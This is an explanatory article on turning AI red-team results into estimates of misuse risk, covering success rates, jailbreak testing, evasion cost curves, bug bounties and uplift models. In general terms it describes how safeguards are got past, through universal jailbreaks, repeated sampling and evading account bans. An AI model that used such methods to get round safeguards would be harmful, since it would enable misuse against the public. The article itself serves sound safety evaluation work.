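# Turning AI red-team results into misuse risk: choosing and testing the assumed attackers

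## What red-teaming measures and why a risk estimate also needs attackers

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use safeguards to try to keep people from using them for harm, such as running frauds, breaking into computer networks or making weapons. They train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (programs that sort text into harmful and harmless) over users' requests and the models' answers, and ban accounts that keep trying to misuse the system. Developers and government institutes test these safeguards with red teams, which are people or programs that play the adversary and try to get past them. The results show how hard the safeguards are to beat, but companies and regulators usually want to know how much harm will follow once the system is in use. Estimating that from red-team results requires assumptions about how many people will attack the system, how skilled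 and persistent they are, and what they want.

Suppose a chat assistant is capable of helping someone attack a hospital's computer network. Specialists write down 100 requests that a person planning such an attack would want answered. The assistant refuses all of them when asked plainly. A tester then looks for a jailbreak, a way of asking that makes the model give help its safeguards should block. With ten tries allowed per request, the tester gets useful answers to 30 of the 100, so the attack success rate is 30 percent at ten tries. A single way of asking that worked on nearly the whole list would be a universal jailbreak, which is more worrying because its finder can reuse it with no extra work and pass it on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses that name only if the method is automatic or trivial to carry out and the answers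 match what the model would give without safeguards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge" for whatever decides which answers count as useful, which can be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another AI model.

### Why a success rate is not a frequency of misuse

The 30 percent in the example is a share of 100 requests that specialists wrote, not of users or crimes, and more testing on the same list will not change that.

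Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only relative to a threat model. The threat model has three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of goals (which harmful requests come up, and how often), and the conditions under which the attacker works. If the distribution changes, so does the true rate. Suppose half of the 100 requests are mild and half severe, and the tester got answers to 25 of the mild ones and 5 of the severe ones. If real attackers send severe requests 95 percent of the time, their success rate against the same assistant with the same safeguards is 12 percent, not the measured 30 percent. The paper mainly criticizes comparisons of rates between systems or between attack methods. Such a comparison can be fair if both tests assume the same distribution of goals, but a forecast needs the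 assumed distribution to match that of real attackers.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this requirement distributional validity and adds that a harm rate is not a property of a model, because it also depends on how the tester elicits harmful output, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

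Organisers also select, pay and brief the testers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of earlier exercises, found that organisers seemed to pick team members to cover a variety of risk areas, and that a team's makeup shaped what it produced. Variety is a sensible aim when looking for flaws, and in every case study the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But choosing people for variety is a poor way to draw a sample, just as a pollster who chose respondents for the range of their opinions could not report the result as public opinion.

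*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian et al., 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and shows that testers worked under widely different terms. Some exercises gave them thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some used crowdworkers with no stated expertise, while others used licensed professionals or security practitioners. Organisers motivated testers with fixed pay, prize money or an appeal to contribute to AI safety, and instructions for human testers often listed things they must not do.

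The same researchers then tested how much the instructions alone matter. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them into 45 versions that named different harms at different levels of detail. They gave each version to the same attacking AI model, with the same attack method and the same judge, and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm either very broadly or very specifically than when they fell in between, and more often with short or long instructions than with medium ones. Worked examples were associated with higher success rates, and explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Because language models are known to be sensitive to wording, the researchers call the existence of an effect close to a foregone conclusion. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be on human testers,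 but it is direct evidence about automated attackers, which much red-teaming now uses.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, takes the same view of the wider literature. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the red team's composition and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly influence what an exercise finds. They also warn that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. Kaur gives an example for the simplest kind of test, a fixed list of prompts. If the question is whether a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, a list of 520 prompts with no harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is close to no evidence.

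Red-team results can overstate or understate what real attackers would achieve. Hired testers may do better than most attackers because they are skilled and paid and need not fear the police. They may also do worse. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, points out that an organisation may be unable to match a malicious actor's resources, time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that realistic imitation can be too dangerous or unethical. There is no standard correction factor for converting testers' results into an estimate for real attackers.

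### The missing step, written as a sum

In words, the step goes like this. List the types of attacker who might try to cause the harm. For each type, estimate how many serious attempts they will make in a year, how likely an attempt is to get past the safeguards and end in harm, and how much damage one success does. Multiply the three numbers, and add up the results over all types:

$$\text{yearly harm} = \sum_{i} N_i \times p_i \times D_i$$

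Here $N_i$ is the number of attempts by attackers of type $i$, $p_i$ is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards and completes the harm, and $D_i$ is the damage per success. We can split $p_i$ into $g_i \times c_i$, where $g_i$ is the chance of getting past the safeguards and $c_i$ is the chance of completing the harm once past them. Of these quantities, red-teaming provides evidence only about $g_i$. The table continues the hospital example with made-up numbers.

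| Factor | Novices | Skilled criminals | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year ($N$) | 100 | 2 | Assumed |
| Chance of getting past safeguards ($g$) | 5% | 50% | Red-teaming, so far as the testers resemble the attackers |
| Chance of then completing the harm ($c$) | 1% | 20% | Partly tests of what the model can do; the rest assumed |
| Damage per success ($D$) | $10 million | $10 million | Assumed, perhaps from past incidents |
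| Yearly harm | $0.5 million | $2 million | Product of the rows above |

The total is $2.5 million a year. If better safeguards halve both groups' chance of getting past them, the total falls to $1.25 million. If the safeguards stay the same but the assessor assumes that skilled criminals will make 20 attempts a year instead of 2, the total rises to $20.5 million, even though the red team's results are unchanged.

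The sum has to run over attacker types because skilled attackers are better both at beating safeguards and at the crime itself. An assessor who used averages over all 102 attempts would multiply a 5.9 percent chance of getting past the safeguards by a 1.4 percent chance of completing the harm and get about $0.8 million, a third of the right answer.

Some of these attackers would have succeeded without any AI. Uplift is the increase in risk from the same attackers when the system is available. Suppose an attacker of type $i$ has a chance $b_i$ of completing the harm unaided, and attackers stopped by the safeguards still have that chance. Then the chance with the system available is $g_i c_i + (1-g_i)\,b_i$, and subtracting $b_i$ gives $g_i\,(c_i - b_i)$. The formula for uplift is therefore the same sum with $c_i - b_i$ in place of $c_i$. Using it requires an estimate of $b_i$, another quantity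 that red teams don't measure.

This is ordinary risk assessment. NIST recommends estimating likelihood and impact for each combination of attacker and harm, and tells developers to consider the attackers' motivation, willingness, capacity and number. It also notes that harming the public often takes a chain of tasks, only some of which the model helps with, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model does. The guidance leaves developers to find the figures.

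Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money, shows why a risk estimate must consider attackers as well as models. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, observe that language models write good phishing emails cheaply. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center saw no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Writing the emails was probably not what limited phishers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that attackers may simply have been slow to adopt the tools, and figures from 2023 don't show how much AI-written phishing there is today. Still, no test of the models could have predicted that a capability so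 easy to demonstrate and obtain would make no visible difference to the number of reported attacks for at least a year.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, says that red-teaming can quantify how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, "but more research is needed to relate that to overall risk." It also says that the methods for turning such tests into a number that could settle a deployment decision are underdeveloped. Clymer and colleagues likewise found that the field had no systematic way to get from tests of safeguards to estimates of risk.

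### Three ways of supplying the attackers

**An explicit calculation** puts a number in every cell of a table like the one above. Clymer and colleagues built a detailed version, an "uplift model" based on the time attackers must spend, and the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents it as the link between red-team results and overall risk. The calculation requires consistent definitions and an assumed number of attackers at each combination of skill, persistence and intent. Clymer and colleagues, for example, count something as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. If the threshold were two days, there would be more attempts, each with a smaller chance of success, so combining the number of attempts under one definition with the success rate under the other would give a meaningless result. The advantage of this method is that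 a critic can change one number and see how the result changes. The drawback is that it produces a single figure that looks like a measurement, although several of the inputs are the opinions of surveyed experts.

**A red team stronger than any relevant attacker** is meant to make the attacker mix unnecessary. Because a bad actor might put in much more effort than the testers, Shah and colleagues propose giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system with looser thresholds. NIST recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker and making up any shortfall with more access or an easier task. This method assumes that the team could do whatever a real attacker could. That requires more than individual skill, because twenty testers with two weeks have to find whatever anyone would find over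 a year, including a jailbreak that an amateur discovers by luck and posts online.

If the claim is true and the team fails, $g_i$ is small for every type of attacker, but not necessarily zero. By Kaur's figures, it takes 299 independent trials without a success to rule out a success rate of one in a hundred, with a five percent chance of being wrong. At 1,000 attempts a year, a rate just under that still allows nearly ten breaches, so the assessor still needs to know the number of attackers. If the team succeeds, the safeguards need strengthening, but the method gives no estimate of harm. In both cases, someone has to decide beforehand which attackers are "relevant".

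**A verbal argument about likely attackers** is the remaining option when an assessor neither calculates the risk nor claims dominance. Shah and colleagues expect early safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy) to rely heavily on qualitative evidence of this kind. Clymer and colleagues accept that experts may do without a model when the result is clear-cut, for instance when jailbreaking the assistant plainly takes longer than its help would save. In closer cases, the problem with a verbal argument is its vagueness. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested AI assistants of the time on realistic questions from attackers, and found that the assistants usually complied but were only moderately accurate. They then argued from the attackers' side that the operational gain was limited and the potential for damage modest, and rated the risk "moderate". That judgement is more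 careful than a success rate alone would support, but one reader may take "moderate" to mean one serious incident a year and another fifty. An assessor who argues in words makes the same assumptions about $N_i$, $c_i$ and $D_i$ as one who calculates, and should describe the attackers specifically enough that later evidence could prove the description wrong.

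## Recording red-team results by effort instead of a single success rate

The hospital example gave novices a 5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards and skilled criminals a 50 percent chance. An assessor can't derive those two numbers from a result like "30 percent at ten tries", because it pools all the testers and covers only one level of effort. To estimate how far a bored teenager would get in an evening, or a professional in three months, the assessor needs to know how far each tester had got after each amount of effort.

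### How the success rate grows with tries

The simplest measure of effort is the number of tries. If each try at a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1 percent for one try, about 60 percent for 90 tries and about 98 percent for 400. A success rate therefore means very little without the number of tries, $K$. Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued a published comparison in which one attack scored 89 percent with 392 tries at each request, while its rival scored 31 percent with one try at each.

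The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same and that the tries are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. This is roughly true of a script that sends the same request repeatedly, but not of a person who reads each refusal and adapts, because $p$ rises as the person learns and falls when they run out of ideas. The developer can also adapt, by banning the account or fixing the flaw. The formula could therefore overestimate or underestimate the success of human attackers, which is a good reason to measure their progress instead of computing it.

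Scripts have a different problem because some requests are harder than others. Suppose two assistants each answer 10 percent of 100 requests on the first try. One has a 10 percent chance of answering each request on every try. The other always answers the same ten requests and never answers the rest. After 50 tries at each request, the first assistant has answered nearly all 100, while the second has still answered only ten.

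Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran three automated attacks against two models on 159 harmful requests, with two different judges. They used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries. Putting each request's measured rate into the formula underestimated the true share by 12 percentage points on average and never overestimated it. This happens because a request with a one-in-200 chance of success per try will more likely than not show no success in 100 tries. The formula then predicts that the request will never succeed, although it is 99 percent likely to succeed within 1,000 tries.

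Their remedy is to estimate how the chances are spread across requests, using a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). If $A_n$ is the share of requests answered within $n$ tries, the share answered within a larger number $N$ is approximately

$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. With 70 percent answered after 100 tries and $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 85 percent. This cut the average error to 1.7 points. It only works if someone has logged the tries and successes for every single request, and the fitted $\alpha$ holds only for that request list, attack, model and judge.

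### Judges, tries and variants

The same model can have very different success rates depending on how its answers are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests. It used three judges: a check for the absence of stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. One attack had the highest success rate of the eight under the phrase check (96.0 percent) and the lowest under the language model (2.7 percent). The researchers read 50 of the answers this attack drew from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request.

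The number of tries also changed which attack ranked higher. With up to 25 answers per request, one attack beat a rival that got a single answer by 64 percent to 32. When both could use up to five answers, the rival won by 66 percent to 16. That change also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Feng and colleagues found a cleaner reversal, in which one attack trailed another at one try but led at 15 tries.

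Nguyen and colleagues then sent the 50 requests, unaltered, 100 times each to a model that had answered none of them when asked once. The phrase check now counted 100 percent of the requests as answered, the classifier 80 percent and the language model 50 percent, while the researchers' own informal reading gave about 42 percent. Repetition therefore does get past some safeguards, but it also gives judges more chances to make a mistake. For any system, if each request is tried 50 times and every answer is a failure, a judge that wrongly passes 1 percent of failed answers will still count 39.5 percent of requests as successes. The models were small, and the researchers neither repeated the runs nor validated the language-model judge, so their percentages are weak evidence about large commercial systems.

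The other study, from May, deals with attacks that come in many variants. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to publishing results for only one or a few settings of an attack. They want researchers to report the success rate of the best variant, the mean over all variants tested, and the union, which is the share of requests that at least one variant got the model to answer. They tried this with two attacks on 100 requests.

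| Attack | Model | Best variant | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 variants | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| 9 variants | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| 36 variants | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| 36 variants | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| 36 variants | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

These three numbers correspond loosely to three kinds of attacker. Someone who runs the attack with arbitrary settings can expect the mean success rate. Someone who has heard which settings work gets the best rate, and someone patient enough to try them all gets the union. In a single test of the 36-variant attack on Mistral-7B, these rates ranged from 16 to 100 percent.

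Maple and colleagues argue that even the best variant's figure can understate the exposure, because attackers needn't stop at one variant. They are answering the objection that the best variant is the right thing to report because it shows what an attacker can actually do. Their argument seems right, but the table doesn't show that reaching the union takes up to 36 runs per request. Part of the gain may also come from repetition alone. Chouldechova and colleagues succeeded on 83 percent of 160 requests to a small model without using any attack, by asking each one 50 times at a setting that makes answers very random.

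### Building an evasion cost curve

Tries are a poor unit for comparing people with scripts, since a script makes thousands of tries for almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues use time instead. Their evasion cost curve shows how many harmful requests a tester has got answered after each hour spent getting past the safeguards, and each tester gets a separate curve. Here are two made-up curves for the hospital list of 100 requests:

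| Hours spent | Hobbyist's answers | Professional's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 15 |
| 40 | 6 | 70 |

Suppose 90% of attackers resemble the hobbyist and quit after two hours, while the other 10% resemble the professional and continue for 40 hours. The average attacker gets 7.9 answers. With equal numbers of each, the average is 35.5. An assessor can recalculate the average for any mix of attackers without running another test. Clymer and colleagues use the curves for a single type of attacker, a novice with less than $30,000, and rely on the testers being more capable than that novice. They then use the curves in a separate risk calculation.

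Every step in making a curve affects its shape, beginning with the request list. Specialists write requests for each stage of the path to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would need, and keep the list from the people who build the safeguards. Too many easy requests would make the curve climb early. Requests can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which Anthropic paid outsiders to try to get past its classifiers on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only four of the outsiders' reports contained a successful answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

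Testers may take the requests in any order, so they can do the easy ones first. A real attacker needs answers roughly in the order the work requires them, so the early part of the curve is probably too high. Clymer and colleagues accept this as a conservative assumption. A developer who wants a tighter estimate can have specialists work out the likely order and start different testers at different points in it.

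A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the same model would give without safeguards. Partial scores are needed because getting past safeguards often makes the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. Counting every non-refusal as a full answer would therefore put the curve too high.

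Pass marks have a similar effect. In the contest that Sharma and colleagues describe, nine reports had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected one, but none had more than five when graders required the full detail. Many of the high-scoring answers were also long or vague, and covered the grader's checklist without being much use. Partial scores don't completely solve this, because a curve that adds them up counts ten half-answers the same as five complete ones, even though a novice who can't fill the gaps may get nothing from the half-answers.

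Testers also get more feedback than attackers do. Clymer and colleagues let testers submit an answer every five minutes and tell them its score, whereas a real novice may discover a wrong answer only when the work fails. This feedback makes the curve rise sooner. Fining testers for wrong submissions would be more realistic, but only if they don't already know the answers.

The organisers measure the effect of account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses and produce erratic results. In the main test, testers keep their accounts. The organisers tell them when the system would have banned them and add the time needed to get a new account to their total. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.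 If each ban adds ten hours, a tester who got 20 answers in 15 hours with three bans is plotted at 45 hours. An error in the time added per ban shifts the curves of careless testers most, because they trigger the most bans.

The test must also simulate patching, because it compresses months of use into a short time. The developer in the example updates its safeguards every 24 hours, using jailbreaks it has detected. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list in an afternoon, before any update, while a real attacker who can use only a few answers a day might lose the jailbreak after the first few. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch every 24 hours or after $N$ answered requests, whichever comes first, where $N$ is the most that a real attacker could use in a day (3 in their example). If the patches work, each universal jailbreak that testers find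 then adds only a small step to the curve instead of sending it straight up. When jailbreaks are too rare to show whether patches work, the developer can make several variations of one and give them to different testers.

Finally, the developer combines the curves into a distribution, which gives the chance of having any number of requests answered after any amount of time, and extends it beyond the hours tested. Extending it is the weakest step, because the developer has to assume whether someone will find a universal jailbreak after testing ends. A smooth line through the first 40 hours, for example, leaves out one that someone might find in hour 200. Clymer and colleagues recommend conservative extrapolation for developers who test only occasionally, but prefer that testing continue throughout deployment, perhaps as a bug bounty, so that developers can measure results instead of extrapolating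 them. Combining the curves also removes the record of who produced each one, so an assessor who may want to weight hobbyists and professionals differently has to keep the separate curves.

### Bug bounties and the hours that end in failure

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. This can draw many people to attack a system, but because they are paid for successes, the records are mostly of successes. For the contest with the ten weapons questions, Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and received 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues had to estimate afterwards the hours testers had spent. They divided the usage logs into intervals, counted those in which a tester had sent at least one request, and chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 participants had given in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval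 from 3,242 to 7,417. It may be too high, since people can overstate their hours.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the safeguards. Because the versions received unequal amounts of testing, the comparison divides the number of serious jailbreaks by the number of requests testers sent. A jailbreak was serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The oldest version had 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 requests, and the newest had one in 198,000. This correction is sensible, but it counts a script's thousandth variation as the same effort as an expert's carefully planned attempt. The rules also changed between versions. Later testers saw sample questions with grading guides, earned more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and faced four new questions.

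The newest version shows what is lost when results leave out failed hours. The tester who found the one serious jailbreak reported 30 hours of work, while all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736. If they were all equally able and discoveries came at a steady rate, the best estimate would be one discovery per 1,736 hours, almost sixty times the finder's figure, though a single discovery is consistent with anything from about 300 to 70,000 hours. But perhaps the finder was one of five experts who spent 30 hours each. In that case an expert would need closer to 150 hours per discovery, and novices might never make one. These two readings lead to very different risk estimates, and we can't choose between them without hours broken down by tester. Average discovery times don't help, because they leave out everyone who found nothing.

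Who does the testing can matter as much as how many hours they spend. On an intermediate version of the safeguards, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### The record to keep for each tester

| Item | What to write down | What goes wrong without it |
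|---|---|---|
| Hours | Every session, including fruitless ones, and when and why the tester stopped | Success looks quicker than it is |
| Tries | All requests and answers in order, with tries and successes counted per request | Nobody can forecast the result of more tries |
| Prior knowledge | Experience with jailbreaks and with the subject; what the organisers revealed about the safeguards | The assessor can't match testers to types of attacker |
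| Tools | Scripts, other AI models, budget | A script's output passes for a person's skill |
| Pay | Wage, prizes and the conditions for earning them | A tester who has stopped trying looks like a safeguard that holds |
| Quality of answers | A score for each answer against the unprotected model, and the answer itself | Nobody can apply a different judge or pass mark later |

The effect of pay on red-team results is easy to overlook. In the ten-question contest, an answer qualified for a reward once it had half the detail of the unprotected model's answer, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers with sufficient incentives might have found more powerful attacks. If a curve levels off at that point, the prize rules may be the reason.

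Much of this data is easy to collect, but it has to be collected during the test. Anthropic already asked applicants whether they were newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters, and joining those answers to hours and scores would give a curve for each group. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to correct a success rate afterwards unless the logs are very detailed. They had to run their own experiments because the logged data weren't sufficient for their reanalysis.

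## Calculating deployment risk from effort curves

An evasion cost curve shows how long it takes to get requests answered despite the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues turn that time into a risk estimate by assuming that attackers eventually give up. Causing serious harm takes weeks or months of work, and the more time safeguards add, the fewer attackers will finish. Their calculation, the uplift model, is the clearest published method for getting from red-team results to expected harm. The AI Security Institute developed it with Redwood Research (a non-profit research group), MIT and MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers), and says it is not the only way to make this estimate.

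### Inputs and equations

The model compares three situations, in which attackers have no AI assistant ("none"), an assistant that answers every request ("pre", for pre-mitigation), or the same assistant with safeguards ("post"). The table lists the inputs, with made-up example values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Expected number of attempts a year | Surveyed experts | 10 |
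| $D$ | Expected damage per successful attempt | Surveyed experts | $1 billion |
| $f_T(t)$ | Distribution of the time $T$ that attackers will spend on an attempt | Surveyed experts | Exponential, mean 50 days |
| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Chance that an attempt lasting time $t$ succeeds without the assistant | Surveyed experts | 2% from day 200, zero before |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | The same chance with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of what the model can do | 2% from day 100, zero before |
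| $Q$ | Harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time, with no safeguards in the way | Experts, using the same tests | 2 a day |
| $E(r)$ | Total time lost to safeguards in getting $r$ requests answered | Red team | 60 days for 200 requests |

Red-teaming supplies only the last row. In each of the three situations, the expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers, with the chance at each time $t$ weighted by how common it is for attackers to spend that long. Multiplying by $a$ gives the expected number of successes a year, and multiplying that by $D$ gives the expected damage. This is the earlier sum of $N_i \times p_i \times D_i$ with only one type of attacker, whose chance of success now depends on how long they keep going. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with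 no assistant, $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$.

Experts estimate $p_{\text{none}}$ and $p_{\text{pre}}$ directly. The model then derives $p_{\text{post}}$ from the red team's results:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Without safeguards, an attacker needs $r/Q$ days to get through $r$ requests. With safeguards, the attacker gets there $E(r)$ days later, with the same chance of success. On a graph of the chance of success against time, safeguards therefore move each point of the curve to the right by $E(r)$ days without changing its height. At two requests a day, if safeguards add 10 days to the first 50 requests and 60 days to all 200, the point at day 25 moves to day 35 and the point at day 100 moves to day 160. So in this model, safeguards never stop an attacker who is patient enough, and they reduce risk only because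 others run out of patience.

The $p_{\text{pre}}$ in the paper's formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ must be a misprint. By the paper's definitions, the integral should contain $p_{\text{none}}$, a curve that the paper defines but never uses in an equation. Anyone who used the formula as printed would subtract the risk from an unprotected assistant, and would get a negative uplift whenever the safeguards had any effect.

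### The 200-request example

Suppose the harm takes 200 answered requests. An attacker with the unprotected assistant gets 2 a day, so they need 100 days. Of those who get that far, 2 percent succeed, and the rest fail because of problems the assistant can't fix. Persistence is exponential with a mean of 50 days, so attackers drop out at a constant rate and the share still working after $t$ days is $e^{-t/50}$.

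Without safeguards, $e^{-100/50}$, or 13.5 percent, of attackers last the 100 days. With ten attempts a year, that gives $10 \times 0.135 \times 0.02 = 0.027$ expected successes a year, or one every 37 years. Safeguards add 60 days, and only $e^{-160/50}$, or 4.1 percent, of attackers last 160 days. Expected successes fall to 0.008 a year, or one every 123 years, and expected damage falls from $27 million a year to $8 million.

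The safeguards have cut the risk by a factor of 3.3, which is $e^{60/50}$. The exponent is the 60-day delay that the red team measured, divided by the 50-day average persistence that the experts guessed. The number of attempts, the damage, the 2 percent and the original 100 days all cancel out. This formula holds only for exponential persistence. An assessor who had guessed 25 days instead of 50 would credit the same safeguards with a factor of 11.

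The 60-day delay is an invented figure, and real delays vary enormously. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team were experts, and breaking in once takes much less work than collecting 200 answers despite bans and patches. But if six hours were the whole delay, the safeguards would cut the risk in the example by half a percent. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models, released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. Dividing the 60-day delay by 40 gives a day and a half, which would cut the risk by 3 percent.

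The calculation also needs a separate curve for each tester, because using the mean delay underestimates the risk. Clymer and colleagues treat $E(r)$ as a random variable because some testers are much faster than others. Suppose the safeguards delay half of the attackers by 10 days and the other half by 110. The average delay is still 60 days, but expected successes rise from 0.008 to 0.013 a year, and nearly nine-tenths of them come from the fast half.

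Uplift is the increase in expected successes over what attackers would achieve without any assistant. If the same work takes 200 days unaided, attackers achieve 0.0037 expected successes a year. The uplift is then 0.023 without safeguards and 0.0045 with them.

Now suppose that unaided attackers need only 150 days. They achieve 0.0100 successes a year, which is more than the 0.0082 with the safeguarded assistant, so the uplift is negative. This implies that releasing the assistant would reduce risk, because attackers would spend 60 days trying to get past its safeguards when they could have finished sooner alone. Some might do that, but a risk estimate shouldn't rely on it. The equations allow the shifted curve to drop below the unaided one. The simplest repair is to use the higher of $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ at each $t$, which makes the uplift in this case zero.

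### Which way the assumptions err

Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but advise caution when a safety case is highly sensitive to the model's details. The inputs may also be hard to find. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to set common danger thresholds for AI companies with a similar calculation, but judged the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a number.

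The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false, but that all can be made conservative, so that any error makes the risk estimate too high. As they stand, most of the assumptions seem more likely to make the estimate too low.

**The model assumes nobody succeeds in under two weeks.** It counts only attempts longer than that, so it misses any faster success. This could be a serious omission for harms that take only a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues accept that their safety case is hard to justify there. An assessor can shorten the minimum, but must then re-estimate $a$ and $f_T$ to match. The 200-request example doesn't fully follow the two-week rule, since 24 percent of its attackers give up sooner and shouldn't count as making attempts. Replacing them with attackers who last longer raises both results by about a third, to 0.036 and 0.011,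 but leaves the factor of 3.3 unchanged.

**The number of attempts is fixed and they are spread evenly over time.** This leaves out people who try only because the assistant exists. Anterola and colleagues also multiply attempts by chance of success and by harm, but they allow AI to raise any of the three. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift". There is some sign of extra interest. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that, after a more capable version of ChatGPT came out, hundreds of people began asking it about poisons and bioweapons. Asking a question takes much less effort than a two-week attempt, though, and some of those users were presumably just curious.

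If the assistant doubled the attempts in the example from 10 to 20, the uplift with safeguards would be 0.0126, nearly three times the earlier 0.0045. Setting $a$ to 20 gives only 0.0090, because the model uses the same $a$ with and without the assistant and so subtracts the successes of ten baseline attempts that would not have happened. A conservative estimate therefore needs a separate value of $a$ for each case. The model could also overestimate the uplift, if bans and the threat of being reported to the police deter people from trying.

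**Attempts are independent.** Links between attempts do not by themselves change the expected number of successes. Ten attackers who each have a 0.08 percent chance produce 0.008 expected successes even if they all succeed or fail together. But attackers also share what they find. When someone posts a jailbreak, $E(r)$ drops for everyone who reads the post, so a curve from a tester working alone overestimates the delay. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by letting testers search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets while the assistant is in use.

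**The assistant doesn't change the harm per success or how long attackers persist.** The equations let $p_{\text{pre}}$ exceed $p_{\text{none}}$ for any reason, including better advice, but they keep $D$ and $f_T$ the same in all three situations. An assistant might raise $D$ by helping attackers reach larger or better-defended victims, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls "target uplift". It might also keep people going for longer by giving them early progress. Leaving out either effect makes the estimate too low. Constant refusals could instead discourage people, and leaving that out would make the estimate too high. Anterola and colleagues also hold the harm per success fixed in their main calculations for cyberattacks, although their equation lets AI increase it.

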